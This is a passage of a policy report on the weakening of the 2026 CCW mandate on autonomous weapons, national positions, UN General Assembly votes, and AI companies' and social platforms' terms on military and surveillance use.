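Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text got weaker. Løvold clearly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

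1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening, the main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft referred to a "framework protocol". Few people seemed to know what that was.
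4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases in the two o'clock version. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

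The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can stop a decision, and the size of the majority made little difference. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said the rules had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both reactions are fair, since governments agreed to write something, but Russia and the United States can block it again in 2028.

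The mandate doesn't settle what the instrument will cover, so the experts could in principle add rules on the data behind a target list. Privacy International wants a binding agreement with "clear limits on the data feeding these systems", transparency duties and no general exception for national security. Its proposal is the only one here that explicitly includes social media data. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, also referred to AI "in the targeting cycle" when she criticised the result. But the experts couldn't keep a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets, so they are unlikely to agree on limits for intelligence files.

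### Where governments stand

The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions at the conference, though it has sometimes been willing to give such norms a wide scope. A political declaration on military AI that the State Department launched in 2023 covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and asks governments to train the people who use them. Its scope is broader than anything in the experts' talks, but it is voluntary and leaves each government to judge its own conduct.

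Russia argued that existing law governs autonomous weapons. It also raised procedural objections and blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. In an earlier paper that Jurist describes, Russia wrote that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states. Türkiye agrees that the experts' work shouldn't lead to a binding agreement.

European governments disagree on how to restrict autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for a binding protocol, along with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European countries proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. A drone that receives its target from a commander's list would normally be regulated under this proposal.

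China's best-known proposal, also from 2022, would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those with all five of a set of features. These include being impossible to stop once started and being able to develop beyond what people expect by learning from their surroundings. A drone with an off switch would therefore remain legal under this definition, regardless of how it got its target.

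The campaign's counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. Edwards cites the campaign's figure of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the middle of the conference, and Jurist describes those 98 as supporting an instrument or being open to one. Stop Killer Robots (2026) used a stricter measure in August and found that over 70 states were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. These included 66 members of the CCW, just over half of its membership.

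### The route through the General Assembly

Løvold thinks that governments that want a treaty will now have to negotiate it outside the CCW. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions both came from such talks, but Russia and the United States did not join either treaty.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no country can veto its resolutions. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks in New York on autonomous weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In November 2025 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed another resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. This time the United States also voted against. The resolutions aren't binding, but they show that a treaty conference outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would have many participants.

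Separate UN talks cover AI in the military domain as a whole. Privacy International presented human rights recommendations there, at a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. Threat scores fit much better into these talks because nobody first has to show that the software is part of a weapon. The talks are still only "informal exchanges" and are years behind those on autonomous weapons.

### Company terms

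AI companies have tried to keep armies from using their models for certain purposes, and social platforms have tried to withhold data, but both have had limited success.

Several AI companies have loosened their restrictions on military use. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. In November 2024, Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its Llama licence. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms.

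The largest dispute came in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to give up its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The dispute had little to do with target lists. A program that reads foreigners' posts, scores them and sends the results to an officer falls under neither exception. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company supported using its models for lawful foreign intelligence.

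OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. The wording it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit's strength depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which often requires only human judgment. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies in force when it signed, so any later weakening of the directive shouldn't affect the limit.

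The June memorandum then made it harder for companies to impose such limits. Agencies must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Mondaq. *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026) reports that companies may not alter models in military use without prior approval. An army has good reasons to want software that doesn't change during an operation, but a company that found officers using its model to score civilians badly would apparently need the government's permission to make the model refuse.

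Social platforms have rules that apply more directly to the data. Facebook and Instagram told developers in March 2017 that they couldn't use the platforms' data to provide surveillance tools, and Twitter, now X, adopted similar restrictions. These terms bind companies that get data under an agreement with the platform, which Clearview AI did not have. Facebook, Twitter and others demanded in 2020 that Clearview stop copying their users' pictures, but two years later it could still offer its search engine to Ukraine.
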